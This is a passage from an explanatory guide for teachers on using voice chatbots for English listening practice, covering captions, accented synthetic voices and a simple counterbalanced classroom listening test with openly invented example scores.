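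The argument against captions is that if Camille reads every question, she is practising reading, and her teacher may mistakenly think she can follow spoken English. The participants in this study were adults doing tasks such as setting alarms, and the researchers didn't measure learning. There seems to be no published experiment on whether captions in a voice chatbot support listening or replace it. Some existing results also don't separate listening from reading. Jin and colleagues' 83.3%, for example, comes from students who had both the audio and the text.

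A reasonable compromise is to play the reply first and show the text only when the pupil taps a button. Captions won't help enough if the reply is too hard, as the pupils in Delhi struggled even with the text on the screen. In that case, translating one difficult word is more useful. Translating the whole reply gets the conversation moving again, but the pupil then doesn't need to understand the English.

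### A local accent or several accents

Some pupils in Delhi asked for a voice with a Hindi accent, and there is some support for the idea. Wu and colleagues cite research in which non-native speakers were less satisfied with synthetic voices whose accent differed from their own, and failed to respond to spoken navigation in unfamiliar accents. Young describes an earlier study in which students found their teacher's non-native pronunciation easier to copy than a synthetic voice's. These findings are more about preferences and reactions than understanding, and they don't come from current chatbots.

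Local accents are hard to find because, according to Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026), in *Accent Vector*, most synthetic voices model American English. Only about a quarter of English speakers have it as a first language, but recordings of other accents are scarce. The researchers found a way round this. They trained an adapter for a multilingual voice model on Spanish recordings while labelling the recordings as English. When the model then reads English text with the adapter attached, it has a Spanish accent. Multiplying the adapter's numbers by a larger or smaller amount makes the accent stronger or weaker:

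$$\text{accented model} = \text{original model} + \alpha \times \text{adapter}$$

When α is 0, the voice is unchanged. The team also produced British, Hindi, German, French and Mandarin accents. They evaluated accent strength and speech quality, but not whether learners understood the accents better. A ready-made accent may also differ from the local one. The Spanish recordings came from speakers of European Spanish, so a class in Mexico would hear an accent from another country.

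The argument for using several accents is that pupils will eventually talk to people from many places. Alves describes a word-learning experiment by Barcroft and Sommers (2005) in which one group heard a single speaker say each word six times, another heard three speakers say it twice each, and a third heard six speakers say it once each. Learners remembered more words when they had heard more speakers. But the experiment didn't vary the speakers' accents, and learning a list of words is less demanding than holding a conversation.

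The choice of voice depends on what the practice is for. A familiar accent makes it easier for nervous beginners to start talking, and it treats the local accent as good English. Older pupils preparing for travel or a listening exam need the accents they will hear there. A class could start with one clear, familiar voice and add another after a few weeks, on topics the pupils already know. It is worth letting local teachers hear an imitated accent first, in case it sounds like mockery.

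### A listening test with ten replies

A teacher can compare two voices in about 20 minutes. The test uses ten six-word replies made of words the class should know, such as "What does your brother eat first?" The teacher records each reply in both voices. Asking the chatbot to read the sentences aloud may work, but someone should check that it doesn't change them.

As when comparing two apps, half the class should start with each voice, and nobody should hear the same sentence twice. The teacher splits the class at random:

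| | Replies 1 to 5 | Replies 6 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| **Group 1** | Voice A | Voice B |
| **Group 2** | Voice B | Voice A |

Pupils hear each reply once, without captions, and write down what they heard. The teacher counts the correct words and accepts bad spelling, so "bruther" is right. Each pupil can get up to 30 words right with each voice. Here are invented results for eight pupils:

| Pupil | Group | Voice A | Voice B | B minus A |
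|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 18 | 23 | +5 |
| 2 | 1 | 21 | 25 | +4 |
| 3 | 1 | 12 | 19 | +7 |
| 4 | 1 | 25 | 26 | +1 |
| 5 | 2 | 22 | 23 | +1 |
| 6 | 2 | 17 | 20 | +3 |
| 7 | 2 | 24 | 23 | −1 |
| 8 | 2 | 13 | 17 | +4 |
| **Total** | | **152 of 240 (63%)** | **176 of 240 (73%)** | **+24** |

Pupils did better with voice B by an average of three words, or 10 percentage points. The average gain was 4.25 words in group 1, which heard voice B second, but only 1.75 in group 2, which heard it first. The order matters because a teacher who had tested only group 1 would have overestimated the difference between the voices.

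Seven of the eight pupils did better with voice B. If the voices were equally clear, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would happen about 7% of the time, so the result suggests that voice B is clearer but is not conclusive. Testing a whole class would give a firmer answer. If nearly everyone gets 28 or more words right with both voices, the sentences are too easy to show a difference.

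Pupils who can't write much English can choose a picture or answer a question in their first language instead of taking dictation. This gives only five answers per voice, so it needs more pupils. But it tests whether they understood the meaning, while in dictation a pupil can write down a word without knowing it.

Pupils 3 and 8 still missed more than a third of the words with the better voice. To find out why, the teacher can give them the ten replies on paper and ask what they mean. Suppose pupil 3 can explain nine and pupil 8 only four. Pupil 3 can read most of the replies but has trouble understanding them by ear, so replaying them, slowing the voice slightly or using a headset may help. Pupil 8 needs easier replies, whichever voice the chatbot uses.
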